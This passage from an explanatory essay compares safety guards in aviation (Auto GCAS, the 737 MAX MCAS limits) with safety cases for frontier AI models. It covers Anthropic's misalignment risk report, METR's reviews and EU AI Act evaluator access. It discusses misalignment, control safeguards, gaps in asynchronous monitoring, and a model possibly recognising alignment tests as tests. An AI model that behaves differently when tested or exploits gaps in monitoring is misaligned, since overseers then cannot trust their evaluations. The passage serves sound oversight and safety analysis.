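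Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived at more than 400 knots. It fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

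By 2021, Auto GCAS had saved at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots (some F-16s have two seats). This is good evidence that a guard can work without any model of how its controller makes decisions, since Auto GCAS couldn't have predicted that a pilot would lose consciousness. But to calculate its failure rate, engineers would also need to know how often it should have acted and didn't.

The task also suits a guard unusually well, because terrain doesn't move, the navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and a single manoeuvre gets the aircraft out of almost every dive. Emergency braking in a car is harder to guard because no map shows where pedestrians will be.

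### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limit on MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. If the aircraft's nose pointed too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Although MCAS contained no machine learning and Boeing's engineers could read all of its code, its safety assessment relied on an output limit and the assumption that pilots would correct any error.

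In the early assessment, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. That version was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it acted only when both the nose angle and the g-force were high. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed. Tail surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, so a single angle sensor could trigger the system.

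The stabiliser could move less than 5 degrees nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations at the new limit could take it from neutral to about its full range. A 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee found that Boeing hadn't made the change clear to key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Part of the review therefore continued to rely on a bound that no longer applied.

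Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. It assumed the pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and move the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns. If they did, repeated activations would be no worse than one, because each would start from the correct position. The classification helped justify relying on one sensor. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

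The pilots' switches stopped MCAS only temporarily. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. The danger came from the total movement, which this limit on each activation did not restrict. If the pilots undo only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree activation, the stabiliser ends up 1 degree further nose-down each time, or 4 degrees after four activations.

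On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to offset it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Repeated MCAS activation also contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

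Boeing's revised software compares two angle sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. It allows only one activation each time the nose angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome that activation by pulling on the control column. The FAA approved the changes in November 2020. The new bound covers each command and also the accumulated effect of the commands, which the original assessment had left to the pilots.

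### Reviews of frontier AI models

No regulator certifies frontier AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft. The closest equivalent is a company's own risk report, which outside reviewers may examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", among other models. One section concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

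Anthropic combines several of the safety-case arguments that Clymer and colleagues described. Its inability argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and its trustworthiness argument is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its control argument covers the case where a model is misaligned anyway. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but it rates prevention only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

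Only some of these safeguards are guards on outputs. Sandboxes and blocking classifiers can stop an action before it takes effect. Much of the monitoring is asynchronous, so it may detect an action only after the model has taken it. That may be enough for a bad change to a program, which engineers can reverse, but not for harm that can't be undone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made a best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They reached that verdict in this way:

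| Kind of evidence | Its part in METR's judgment |
|---|---|
| Limited capability | The main reason for agreeing that the risk was low |
| Safeguards | Not the main reason, and monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested |
| Alignment training and tests | Not the main reason, and the report was inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |

Jurkovic and colleagues gave no percentages for these shares. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They doubted the monitoring because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

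The reviewers mostly concluded that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They didn't conclude that a guard made the models safe, or that evidence from inside the models showed good intentions. The verdict therefore gives little support to either side of the argument about black boxes.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they assessed an argument about the models without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its alignment tests were, partly because the model may have recognised them as tests.

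Reviewers have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. The company wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators'.

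The first results appeared in November and concerned a different risk, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

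### What EU law says about access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the broad models that other companies build on. The Commission can do this if the documents it has requested don't show whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

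Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API alone gives black-box access. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover weights and activations, but the article doesn't mention them. An evaluator could learn from source code how the developer trains and runs a model, but little about what the model has learned. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

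The Act doesn't give every outside evaluator the same right. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

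The Code requires "adequate" access, and what counts as adequate depends on the evaluation. After release, signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators can use this last version to test what the model can do without its filters and refusals, which matters if a safety case relies on limited capability. But they can use all three kinds of access by sending inputs and reading outputs, so the requirement doesn't guarantee access to the model's weights.
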